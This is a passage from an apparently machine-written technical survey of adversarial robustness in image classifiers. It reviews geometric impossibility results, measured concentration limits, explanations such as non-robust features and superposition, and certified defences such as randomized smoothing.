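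MNIST digits enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels have 3,136 values, about as many as a CIFAR-10 picture, yet classifiers for CIFAR-10 were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of CIFAR-10 pictures, which lowers U and so tightens the limit. But the comparison involves only trained networks, so the difference could also arise because CIFAR-10 is harder to learn. They call the question in their title ill-posed because every task has some limit, whose size depends on the data, the norm and the attacker's strength.

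### Every possible image

*Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (Dai and Gifford, 2021) removed the assumption about the data by counting all possible images equally. It considers pictures n pixels wide and high, with h colour values per pixel, and any class that contains at most half of all possible images. For any c > 0, the share of the class's images that keep their label under every change to 2 + c√h·n values is less than 2e^(−2c²). In a colour picture 224 pixels square, changing 634 of the 150,528 values is enough to alter the label of 99 per cent of the images in such a class. With 256 levels per value, an ℓ2 change of 6.3 is also enough, while two random images are typically about 158 apart. For ℓ∞ changes, the bound again approaches the whole range from 0 to 1, so it does not rule out a defence at 8/255.

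The theorem applies to every classifier, and its bound is close to the best possible. Dai and Gifford show that a program that adds up all the values in an image and reports only whether it is bright or dark comes within a constant factor of the limit. However, almost every possible image looks like random static, and photographs are such a tiny share of the total that all of them could be among the 1 per cent that keep their labels. The theorem therefore limits robustness across all possible images, but leaves open whether a classifier can be robust on the pictures people want to classify.

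### Measuring real datasets

In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) measured real datasets instead of relying on assumptions about images. They supposed that a classifier errs on at least a share α of the data, and searched for an error set of that size that grows as little as possible when every point within the attacker's budget is added to it. For ℓ∞ changes, each set they considered was everything outside a collection of boxes. If the best set covers 18 per cent of the data after expansion, geometry alone does not stop a classifier with error rate α from reaching 82 per cent robust accuracy. In most settings, the best trained classifiers fell far short of the limits measured this way.

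Their search might have missed better sets, which would make the true limit higher. In *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021), Prescott, Zhang and Evans searched among half-spaces, the slowest-growing sets in the Gaussian case, and raised the estimated limit for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from about 82 per cent to above 93 per cent. The safest figure for the current record is 73.71 per cent. Gilmer and colleagues had found a similar gap on MNIST in 2018. They constructed a set of errors that held 1 per cent of the digits and was an average ℓ2 distance of 6.59 away, while an ordinary network with a 0.7 per cent error rate had errors only 1.3 away.

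These results are strong evidence that the spread of the data alone does not force classifiers to be as fragile as they are. They are much weaker evidence that 93 per cent is attainable, because the error sets are hypothetical and nobody has trained a classifier that makes its mistakes only there. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) objects that the method leaves out the labels and does not account for whether any training procedure could learn such a classifier, so the realistic limit may be lower. The estimate also cannot be compared directly with the plateau near 90 per cent that Bartoldson and colleagues predicted, because it is based on the true label of the altered picture, while the usual test uses the original label.

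The theoretical case that geometry makes errors on real images unavoidable has not become much stronger since. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, presents the bound for spheres as a warning about geometry rather than proof that robustness on real images is impossible. It adds that real data may lie closer to a structured surface than to a uniform sphere.

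### Random noise and worst-case change

High-dimensional geometry gives a firmer answer to the narrower question of why classifiers that fail under tiny chosen changes cope well with heavy random noise. The linear explanation already implied that, for a weighted sum, random noise must be larger than a chosen change by a factor of the square root of the number of inputs to have the same effect. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extended this result to nonlinear classifiers whose boundaries are nearly flat close to the image.

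If the nearest boundary is at a distance r, the smallest change that crosses it has length r and points straight towards it. This is the worst-case change. A random direction in d dimensions points mostly sideways, and only about 1/√d of each step goes towards the boundary. Random noise therefore has to be about √d times as long as the worst-case change to cross it, or roughly 400 times as long for ImageNet pictures. For an attacker who can combine only m randomly chosen directions, the factor is about √(d/m), which is 10 when m is 1 per cent of d.

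The team tested the second formula on four networks, including two for ImageNet, using 1,000 images for each. When changes were restricted to between 1 and 25 per cent of the dimensions, the size of the change needed was on average within 10 per cent of the prediction. This implies that the boundaries between pairs of classes are fairly flat near ordinary images, and they also looked fairly flat in two-dimensional slices.

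A test with random noise can therefore be misleading. A classifier may withstand noise of length 100 on an ImageNet picture even though a chosen change of length 0.3 would fool it. The error rate under noise is still useful, because the noise is Gaussian and so the first theorem applies without any assumption about photographs. Suppose we add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every value in one picture, ignoring the few values that leave the permitted range. If the classifier gets 1 per cent of the noisy copies wrong, at least half of the copies lie within an ℓ2 distance of 0.23 of an error, although the noise has a length of about 39. To keep errors at least 1 away from most of these copies, the error rate under noise would have to be below Φ(−10), or about 10⁻²³, which is too low to confirm by random sampling.

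### People as a counterexample

The usual reply to the impossibility theorems is that people recognise objects in photographs and hardly notice changes of a few steps per pixel. If human vision is robust, no theorem that covers every classifier can rule out robustness on natural images. The measured limits for real datasets are compatible with this conclusion.

Dai and Gifford argue that their theorem covers people too. They imagine a person who labels each image or leaves it unlabelled, with a computer storing the answers so that the same image always gets the same one. At least half of all possible images look like static and would get no label. The theorem then applies to the labelled images as a class, so a small change can turn most of them into unlabelled ones. A change counts as small here if it alters few values, even if it is obvious to the eye. In their example, a line drawing of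 a parachute laid over a photograph alters few pixels but is plainly visible. The result therefore does not show that people fail under changes they cannot see.

Experiments are better evidence. Dai and Gifford take two studies, by Elsayed and colleagues in 2018 and by Zhou and Firestone in 2019, to show that people can sometimes perceive supposedly imperceptible changes, and that such changes can influence how people classify an image. Elsayed and colleagues gave people limited time to look at the adversarial images, which makes the comparison with classifiers less direct, since a person who can look again may correct a first impression. The labellers in the study by Bartoldson and colleagues had no such time limit, and they also did worse on altered pictures.

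Nobody can compute the input gradient of a person's visual system, so people have only faced the equivalent of black-box attacks, in which the attacker builds the changes on a network and hopes they transfer. People's measured accuracy under these attacks is an upper bound on their robustness, as it is for a defended network, and it may be a looser one. Changes that ruin an undefended network's accuracy barely affect people's, which is good evidence that classifiers could be much more robust than they are, but not that they could be perfectly robust.

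## From 2018: what classifiers learn from data, and why it is fragile

The limits measured on CIFAR-10 leave room for classifiers much more robust than any yet trained, so geometry is probably not the main obstacle. From 2018, several groups looked for the cause in how classifiers learn. Some blamed the patterns that networks pick up from images, and others blamed a shortage of examples or computing power. Researchers later pointed to the way a network stores what it has learned.

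### Useful patterns that people cannot see

Ordinary training rewards a network only for accuracy. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that a network will therefore use any pattern that helps to predict the label, even one that no person would notice. If a permitted change to the image can reverse such a pattern, an attacker can make it count as evidence for the wrong label.

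Their definitions cover two classes, with y = +1 for one and y = −1 for the other. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. It is useful if the average of

y · f(x)

is above zero, so that its sign tends to match the label. It is robust if the average of

min over δ of y · f(x + δ)

is also above zero, where δ runs over the permitted changes. A useful feature that fails the second test is non-robust. Suppose a feature's average is 0.3 and an attacker can push it 0.5 the wrong way on every image. Its average under attack is −0.2, so it now favours the wrong class.

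To find out whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained a new network on images that all looked mislabelled. They altered each training image slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to a chosen target class, then labelled it with that class. A picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained the new network on these images alone, then tested it on unaltered images with the correct labels.

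| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, target class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, target class fixed for each original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Restricted ImageNet contains images from a subset of the ImageNet classes. Guessing would score 10 per cent on CIFAR-10, so the small changes must have carried real information about the target classes. The last row is the strictest test because, if every dog is labelled "cat", a network that learns the visible shape of a dog will call ordinary dogs cats and score lower.

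A second experiment used training images rebuilt to keep only the features that an adversarially trained network relied on. Ordinary training on these images produced a classifier with good accuracy both with and without an attack. Images rebuilt from an ordinary network's features gave good accuracy without an attack but almost no robustness. The training method was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the training data.

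The explanation also predicts that attacks will transfer between networks, because networks trained on similar data should learn similar non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the mislabelled images, and the designs that learned most from them were also the most easily fooled by attacks built on the original network. The explanation implies that restricting the patterns a network can use would make it more robust. Adversarial training partly does this by penalising the use of patterns that an attacker can reverse.

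### Leaks and bugs

The online journal *Distill* published several replies in August 2019. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) pointed out that the altered images might also contain faint traces of robust features from the target class. When targets were chosen at random, he found that these traces could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88 per cent accuracy. This weakens the result in the second row of the table more than the one in the third, where the original image's robust features consistently favour a wrong answer.

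Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that do not depend on shared features. His attack looked for changes that fooled one network while ten others, trained separately for the same task, still gave the correct label. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, it fooled the chosen network 98.6 per cent of the time but transferred to a newly trained one only 0.8 per cent of the time, compared with 52.1 per cent for ordinary PGD.

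He then repeated the mislabelling experiment, always using the next class in the list as the target. A network trained on PGD examples classified 23.7 per cent of unaltered test images correctly. A network trained on his own examples classified only 2.5 per cent correctly and mostly gave the next class in the list, following the pattern of its training labels. His examples evidently carried no useful information about the target class.

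Nakkiran also constructed a task with no non-robust features in the data. Each image is all black (every value −1) or all white (every value +1), with a little pixel noise, and 10 per cent of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 per value. But a deep network trained until it fitted 99.9 per cent of 10,000 examples failed on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. To fit the wrong labels, its output had to change sharply between nearby images. The same network had been robust after its first pass through the data.

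Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had not claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They also noted that Nakkiran's examples do not transfer between models, which fits their view that shared features cause transfer. Adversarial examples that come from useful features and ones that don't both clearly exist, and a white-box attacker can use either. Better fitting would therefore remove some errors but leave those that come from useful features.

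The definition of a useful, non-robust feature is more open to criticism than the experiments. Goh (2019) showed in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* that a useful robust feature combined with a useless fragile one can meet this definition. Nakkiran calls the definition vacuous because every dataset has features that meet it. Ilyas and colleagues accept that it is too loose, but argue that such artificial combinations could not have taught a network to classify unaltered images.

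### When accuracy and robustness conflict

If fragile patterns are useful, training a classifier to ignore them should reduce its accuracy. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) had already proved this for an artificial task in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature, x₁, equals y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise. The other d features are Gaussian with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

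With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, each of these weak features is almost useless on its own, but their average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean of 0.03y is three standard deviations on the correct side of zero. A classifier that uses this average is right 99.9 per cent of the time. An attacker who can change each feature by 0.06 can move every mean from 0.03y to −0.03y, which makes this classifier wrong 99.9 per cent of the time. A classifier that uses only x₁ is right 95 per cent of the time with or without the attack, because a change of 0.06 is far too small to turn +1 into −1.

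No classifier can do well on both clean and robust accuracy. After the attack, an input from class +1 with x₁ = +1 has the same distribution as an unaltered input from class −1 whose x₁ is wrong. Inputs with the wrong x₁ make up 5 per cent of the unaltered data. A classifier with 99 per cent clean accuracy is wrong on 1 per cent of all the data, so it can be wrong on at most a fifth of these inputs. It can therefore be right on at most a fifth of the attacked inputs that look the same, which make up 95 per cent of the attacked data. Its robust accuracy is at most 0.95 × 0.2 = 19 per cent. At 96 per cent clean accuracy, the limit is 76 per cent.

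This conflict comes from the data distribution itself, so more data would not remove it. The model predicts that robust classifiers will lose clean accuracy even when data are plentiful, which is consistent with the gaps measured on RobustBench. Tsipras and colleagues also found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when training sets were small, especially on MNIST, and reduced it when they were large. Under their theory, a defender can only choose how much accuracy to give up.

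### Are real classes too close together?

The trade-off in the artificial task arises because the attacker can make the two classes overlap. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether classes of real images overlap too. For each image, they found the image from a different class that was closest in the ℓ∞ norm. If two images are more than twice the perturbation budget apart, no image lies within the budget of both.

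| Dataset | Budget | Smallest distance between classes in the training set | Smallest distance from a test image to another class in the training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The figures leave out a handful of duplicate or very noisy images. On CIFAR-10 the smallest distance is nearly seven times the budget.

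Yang and colleagues proved that classes separated in this way allow a perfectly accurate and robust classifier. The classifier assigns each image to the nearest class. If the smallest distance between classes is 2r, an unaltered image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from the others. A change smaller than r leaves the image less than r from its own class and more than r from the others, so the classifier's answer stays the same.

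The proof assumes that the classifier knows every image that could belong to each class, whereas a real classifier has only a sample. Separation in the ℓ∞ norm is also a modest requirement, since two CIFAR-10 images are 0.212 apart even if they differ only in one colour value of one pixel, by 54 of the 255 steps. The result is strong evidence against an unavoidable trade-off on these test sets, but it gives no evidence that a network can learn the classifier in the proof from 50,000 images.

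Yang and colleagues blame the loss of accuracy on current training methods, which leave a large gap between training and test accuracy. Adding dropout, which switches off random units during training, narrowed the gap for TRADES and one other method. Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection, arguing that even if a perfect classifier exists, present networks may get some of their accuracy from fragile patterns and lose it when training removes those patterns. The two groups disagree about whether the loss is permanent.

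### How many examples robustness takes

A shortage of data could produce the same gap even if the two goals didn't conflict. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) that robust learning can need many more examples than ordinary learning, even in a simple Gaussian model.

In a version of this model, every input has d values. One class has a mean of +1 or −1 for each value, in a fixed pattern, the other class has the reverse pattern, and every value has Gaussian noise added. Suppose d = 150,528, as for a standard ImageNet picture, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. A learner can take a single labelled example and use its values as the weights of a linear classifier, reversing their signs if the example comes from the second class. The weights are mostly noise, but their signs match the true pattern slightly more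 often than not. Over 150,528 values, this is enough to classify more than 99.9 per cent of new inputs correctly.

An attacker who can change each value by 0.25 also profits from the noise in the weights, since every large weight gives a small change more effect. The classifier's robust accuracy is close to zero. Averaging more examples cancels the noise:

| Examples averaged | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
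|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |
| 4 | over 99.9% | about 45% |
| 9 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The number of examples needed for robustness grows roughly with the square root of the input dimension d, while one example is still enough for clean accuracy. Schmidt and colleagues showed that this gap holds for any training algorithm and any type of model, and they saw a similar gap in experiments on standard image datasets.

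The remedy here is more data, which fits the record on CIFAR-10. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) argue that with enough unlabelled images, robust learning can be almost as easy as ordinary learning. They reason that stability under attack, like the second term of TRADES, does not depend on the correct labels.

*The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) cites a proof by Chen and colleagues that a larger training set can widen the gap between robust and ordinary classifiers in accuracy on unaltered inputs. This is compatible with Schmidt's result, which is about how many examples a robust classifier needs, not how it compares with an ordinary one trained on the same data.

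### Limits on computation and network size

In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018), Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn proposed that classifiers may lack robustness because no practical algorithm can learn it, even from enough data. They first proved that, for a broad set of tasks where a robust classifier exists, relatively few examples are enough to find one, though the search may take exponential time. This is consistent with the result from Schmidt and colleagues, because √d times as many examples still counts as relatively few here.

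They then constructed a task with two classes that a simple linear classifier can quickly learn to separate. A learner with unlimited time could also find a robust classifier from a reasonable number of examples. But no efficient statistical query algorithm can find one, even if the attacker can make only small changes. Statistical query algorithms learn about the data only through averages, each accurate to within some tolerance. They include many standard learning methods, such as versions of gradient descent.

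The construction hides the robust pattern in data whose averages look almost the same whatever the pattern is, so an efficient learner finds only the fragile linear rule. If images were like this, robust accuracy would stay low no matter how much data a defender collected, and raising it would require building in knowledge about images that the learner could not discover for itself. Nobody has shown that images are like this, and the steady gains from more data and larger networks suggest that current methods have not reached such a barrier. However, the large amount of data and computation needed for each further gain is compatible with one.

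In 2021 Bubeck and Sellke found a limit that depends on the size of the network. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* uses the Lipschitz constant, which is the fastest rate at which a function's output can change as its input moves. A low constant means that small changes to an image have small effects. They consider n training examples with d dimensions and some noise in the labels, and a model with p parameters that fits the labels more closely than the noise should allow. Up to logarithmic factors, its Lipschitz constant must be at least about

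√(nd/p).

A model can fit n labels with roughly n parameters, but its Lipschitz constant is then at least about √d. Lowering the constant to around 1 takes about n × d parameters, which would be 154 million for CIFAR-10's 50,000 images of 3,072 values each. Real images vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixel values, so the relevant d is an effective dimension. If it were 100, the law would require 5 million parameters.

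The law is consistent with Mądry and colleagues' finding that adversarial training needs larger networks than ordinary training. It also helps explain why the network in Nakkiran's experiment with black and white squares became fragile when it fitted wrong labels. It suggests using a larger network, or stopping training before the network fits the noise. But a large network is necessary but not sufficient for robustness. Some CIFAR-10 classifiers with more than 154 million parameters remain far from robust, so the law does not explain most of their weakness.

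### Features that share directions

A more recent explanation concerns how networks store features. Many researchers who study the inside of networks think that a network represents a feature as a direction in the space of a layer's outputs. A layer with 500 outputs has room for only 500 directions at right angles to one another, but it can hold many more features if their directions overlap slightly. This is called superposition. If vⱼ is the direction of feature j and aⱼ is how strongly the image activates it, the network reads

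aⱼ + the sum over all other features i of aᵢ(vⱼ · vᵢ).

The sum is interference, and it is small on ordinary images because few features are active at once. An attacker can activate many of them together. If 100 features each overlap with the target by 0.1, raising each by 0.1 adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 to the reading. This is the same accumulation that Goodfellow and colleagues described for pixels, but between stored features.

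Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on small networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. When features were rarer in the training data, the networks packed more of them together, which is called superposition, and were generally easier to attack. Vulnerability dropped temporarily at a stage where the networks arranged features in opposite pairs. Conversely, adversarial training reduced superposition.

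Nobody can count the features in a real network exactly, so Gorton and Lewis measured superposition indirectly in ResNet18, an ImageNet classifier. They trained sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's outputs from a small number of learned features. The autoencoders did this more accurately for adversarially trained networks, which suggests less superposition. In the network's last group of layers, images attacked with PGD activated 2.8 times as many of these features as unaltered images. Both results fit the theory, but adversarial training changes many things in a network, and Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition alone in ResNet18 to test its effect on robustness.

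In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) calculated which attack should work best on a small linear network that squeezes many classes into fewer dimensions. PGD found changes that pointed in almost the predicted direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. When each class had its own dimension, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

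The arrangement of the features also determined how often attacks transferred from one network to another. When features in the training data were uncorrelated, separately trained networks arranged them differently, and attacks transferred 5 per cent of the time. Strong correlations made every network arrange them in nearly the same way, and attacks transferred 98 per cent of the time.

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the final scores. An attack that changes the prediction from truck to car also moves the scores of other classes, such as horse and ship. When the narrow layer had only two dimensions for the ten classes, the overlap between class directions predicted these side effects with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation was 0.16. Transformers without a narrow layer gave a similar result when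 a strong penalty on large weights led them to use few dimensions.

These correlations measure how well the overlap predicts the pattern of an attack, not how easily the attack succeeds. The drop to 0.16 suggests that overlap between classes in the last layer explains little when the layer has enough room, although features in earlier layers may still interfere. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient to cause vulnerability, not that it is necessary. Gorton and Lewis think it may be the main cause. If they are right, the remedy is to store fewer features or use a larger network, and there will always be a trade-off between robustness and the capacity that superposition provides.

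### Which explanations can be true together

Ilyas and colleagues attribute the weakness to non-robust features, which are patterns in the data that are fragile in themselves. In the superposition account of Stevinson and colleagues, the same pattern can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on what else the network represents in the same direction. Gorton and Lewis use superposition to reinterpret the mislabelling experiment, arguing that the altered images teach a new network because they activate interfering combinations of useful features. Both accounts could be partly right, since a network may store fragile patterns in overlapping directions.

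The feature explanation does not require a permanent trade-off either. Ilyas and colleagues describe data on which ordinary training learns a fragile classifier, even though a perfectly accurate and robust one exists and adversarial training finds it. Yang and colleagues believe the same is true of real images. The sharpest conflict is between their view and the claim that a trade-off like the one in Tsipras's artificial task is unavoidable on the same images at the same budget. Too few examples, limited computation and small networks could each add to the problem whichever side is right.

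### Robust classifiers and human categories

Ilyas and colleagues see vulnerability as a mismatch between the patterns a network uses and those people use. Tsipras and colleagues had found that the input gradients of robust networks highlight parts of the image that make sense to people. One might therefore expect robust classifiers to sort images as people do.

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this with images on which two robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed. They used an image generator to produce 1,008 such images from eight classes, such as "lion" and "race car", and four classifiers. Sixty people then chose between the two classifiers' answers, with ten people per image.

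Each classifier matched people's choices between 48.6 and 51.3 per cent of the time on images designed to make it disagree with another model. The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer 85.0 to 86.8 per cent of the time, so the images were not simply ambiguous. Even when all ten people agreed, the classifiers matched them about half the time.

The average of 50 per cent follows from the design, because the two classifiers always disagree and a person can side with only one of them. People did not consistently side with either classifier, although the design allowed for that result. A better measure of the general gap between classifiers and people comes from 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the images. They agreed with individual participants 67.3 per cent of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3 per cent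 of the time.

The images lie far outside the small budgets used in adversarial training, so that training does not directly teach a network where to put its boundaries for them. The experiment included no undefended classifiers, so it does not show whether adversarial training had made the models agree more with people. Earlier work by Golan and colleagues on MNIST and CIFAR-10 suggests that it does, since people tended to side with the robust model when it disagreed with an ordinary one. Reznik and colleagues found no significant link between robust accuracy and agreement with people among the 17 classifiers, but with so few models they could easily have missed a moderate one.

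## From 2018: defences with a mathematical guarantee

Testing a defence against attacks can reveal that it fails but can't prove that it works. A certified defence comes with a proof that no change to the image within a stated size limit alters the model's answer. Researchers had such proofs for small networks by 2018 and for ImageNet classifiers by 2019.

### What a certificate proves

A certificate guarantees that the classifier gives the same answer for every picture within a stated radius of one particular image, measured in a stated norm. The guarantee holds even if the attacker has the weights and uses a method not yet invented, so gradient masking cannot inflate it.

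The person running the classifier can use a certificate without seeing the original of an altered picture. Suppose a picture has a certified radius of 1, and an attacker made it by changing the original by a distance of less than 1. The original then lies within the radius, so the classifier would have given it the same answer.

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly with a certificate of at least a given radius. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy.

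Exact methods determine whether a harmful change exists. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reports that none had scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 internal values. Conservative methods scale better. They either prove that no harmful change exists or give no result, which can happen even when the image is safe.

### Bounds that widen from layer to layer

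Bound propagation is a conservative method. Its simplest form has four steps:

1. Give each pixel value an interval, such as its original value plus or minus 8/255.
2. Compute the lowest and highest output that each unit in the first layer could produce from those intervals.
3. Do the same for every later layer, using the previous layer's intervals as inputs.
4. Compare the final scores. If the lowest possible score of the predicted class is above the highest possible score of every other class, no permitted change can alter the answer.

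The intervals contain every possible value, but they also allow impossible combinations of values. Suppose two units both copy a pixel value between 0.4 and 0.6, and a unit in the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but the method treats the two inputs as independent and gives an interval from −0.2 to 0.2. The intervals in later layers are then calculated from this overly wide one. Before any activation function narrows it, a unit's interval has a width equal to the sum of its input intervals' widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. If those absolute values add up to 3 for every unit, ten layers can widen the intervals by a factor of 3¹⁰, or 59,049.

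Defenders can train a network to keep its bounds narrow, but this limits what it can learn. Training with one such method reportedly drove many of the networks' weights to exactly zero. In 2019, no method of this kind worked on a network large enough for ImageNet.

Other methods use the network's Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit of change in the input. If a two-class classifier chooses a class by the sign of a score s, and its constant is at most K, then changing the image by less than |s|/K cannot change the class. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid K, but it is usually far higher than the network's true constant. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give a K of 1,024, even if the next layer hardly stretches the directions that one layer stretches most.

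*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) describes networks built largely from operations that preserve length, which keeps the bound tight. These networks have up to two billion weights, while most earlier systems of this type had at most 32 million. On ImageNet, the paper reports certified accuracy up to 8 per cent higher than that of earlier Lipschitz models at an ℓ2 radius of 1. The certificate requires no random sampling. However, the networks don't use attention, a central operation in the transformers behind language models, because it has no straightforward Lipschitz bound.

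### A vote among noisy copies

Randomized smoothing works with any classifier f and needs no knowledge of the network's interior. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f would most often assign to copies of the image with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every pixel value. Lecuyer and colleagues were the first to propose this as a defence with a guarantee, and Cohen and colleagues proved the largest radius that can be guaranteed from f's votes on the noisy copies alone. Cohen and colleagues trained f on noisy images, because a network trained only on clean ones classifies very noisy images poorly.

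Nobody can compute the vote exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates it:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common answer, A, as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many of them receive A.
3. Use the count to compute p, a lower bound on the true probability of A. The procedure allows at most a 0.1 per cent chance that this bound is too high.
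4. If p is above ½, return A with the ℓ2 radius σ·Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. Otherwise, abstain.

The proof considers an attacker who moves the image by δ, and with it the whole cloud of noisy copies. The defender knows only that f gives A to at least a share p of the original cloud. Among all classifiers that fit this description, the most vulnerable has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, the same half-space that appeared in the Gaussian isoperimetric theorem. For this classifier, A's share after the move is

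Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ),

where ‖δ‖ is the ℓ2 length of the change. The share stays above ½ as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σ·Φ⁻¹(p). This two-class formula is also safe for more classes, because all the others together have a probability of at most 1 − p.

A defender who wants only the predicted class, without a certified radius, can use far fewer copies. The classifier then abstains if a statistical test shows that the leading class could be ahead of the second by chance. On ordinary ImageNet pictures with σ = 0.25, it abstained 12 per cent of the time with 100 copies and 1 per cent with 10,000. An attacker can exploit this test with a change slightly smaller than the certified radius, which cannot alter the true winner but can bring the vote close enough to a tie that the classifier often abstains.

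### What a radius of 1.16 covers

Suppose σ = 0.5 and about 99,100 of the 100,000 noisy copies receive the same label. After the allowance for chance, p is 0.99. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, the certified radius is

0.5 × 2.33 ≈ 1.16.

Within this length, an attacker could change one pixel value by the whole range from 0 to 255, or 1,000 values by about nine steps each. Moving all 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour picture by the same amount allows only

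1.16 / √150,528 ≈ 0.0030,

or about 0.76/255. The guaranteed ℓ∞ budget is therefore less than one grey level. In an ordinary image file, where values change in whole steps, that ℓ∞ budget permits no change at all, although the ℓ2 guarantee still covers a one-step change to nearly 88,000 of the values.

Covering RobustBench's ImageNet limit of 4/255 would require an ℓ2 radius of about 6.1. Even with σ = 1, f would have to mislabel no more than about six noisy copies in 10 billion, and confirming this would take about 12 billion copies without a mistake. If all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the radius is about 3.8σ, and a million copies raise it only to about 4.4σ.

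Cohen and colleagues showed that no larger radius can be guaranteed from p alone, because for any change longer than the radius, some classifier with the same p would give a different answer. A larger guarantee requires more information about f or a different kind of noise.

The classifier f cannot recognise photographs reliably under the noise that a useful ℓ∞ budget would need. High resolution alone does not make this problem worse, as with the enlarged MNIST digits. A 224 × 224 picture can tolerate four times as much noise as a 56 × 56 version, because averaging each 4 × 4 block of pixels cuts the noise by a factor of four. The ℓ2 radius and the square root of the number of values both grow by the same factor, so the ℓ∞ equivalent does not change.

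### Removing the noise before classification

*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) places a publicly available diffusion model before an ordinary ImageNet classifier. The diffusion model estimates the clean picture from each noisy copy, and the classifier labels the estimate. The smoothing proof holds for any f, so the two networks together can serve as f. DiffPure also cleans pictures with a diffusion model, but without this guarantee.

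They ran the denoiser only once per copy. The usual procedure of many random steps makes sharper pictures but tends to add details that weren't in the original, and can turn the object into something else. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) also found that extra steps introduced variance and lowered clean accuracy.

In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues attributed part of the remaining loss to errors in the denoiser's estimate of the noise. They searched for noise patterns that made the denoised picture especially misleading, then trained the classifier further on the results. The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet at four ℓ2 radii.

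| Method | Noisy copies per image | Test images | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 100,000 | 500 | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 10,000 | 100 | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

With a denoiser, each copy passes through two networks, so one certificate takes about 20,000 model calls. The 2022 result at radius 0.5 was 14 points above the best earlier one. At radius 3, the method fell short of the best earlier defence's 23.4 per cent, possibly because the denoiser adds more content that was not in the original picture when the noise is heavy. The 2025 figures are less certain because they come from only 100 pictures. At 74 per cent, the standard error is more than four points, so the lead over 71.1 per cent could be chance, but the larger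 lead at radius 3 is unlikely to be.

Each figure in the table uses the noise level that worked best at that radius, so no single classifier achieves a whole row. The 2022 classifier that reached 71.1 per cent used σ = 0.25 and certified nothing at radius 1. With σ = 1, the method certified 13.1 per cent at radius 3, but its accuracy without an attack was 60.0 per cent, compared with 88.6 per cent for the same classifier without smoothing.

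### Certified and wrong

A certificate for small ℓ2 changes does not cover rotations or large patches. It also does not guarantee that the classifier's answer is correct. For example, a classifier that labels every picture a dog has an unlimited certified radius for every picture. Certified accuracy counts only correct answers, which testers can identify because they have the correct labels. Someone who submits a new picture does not have its label, and may receive a large radius for a wrong answer.

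### Certifying the text of a vision-language model

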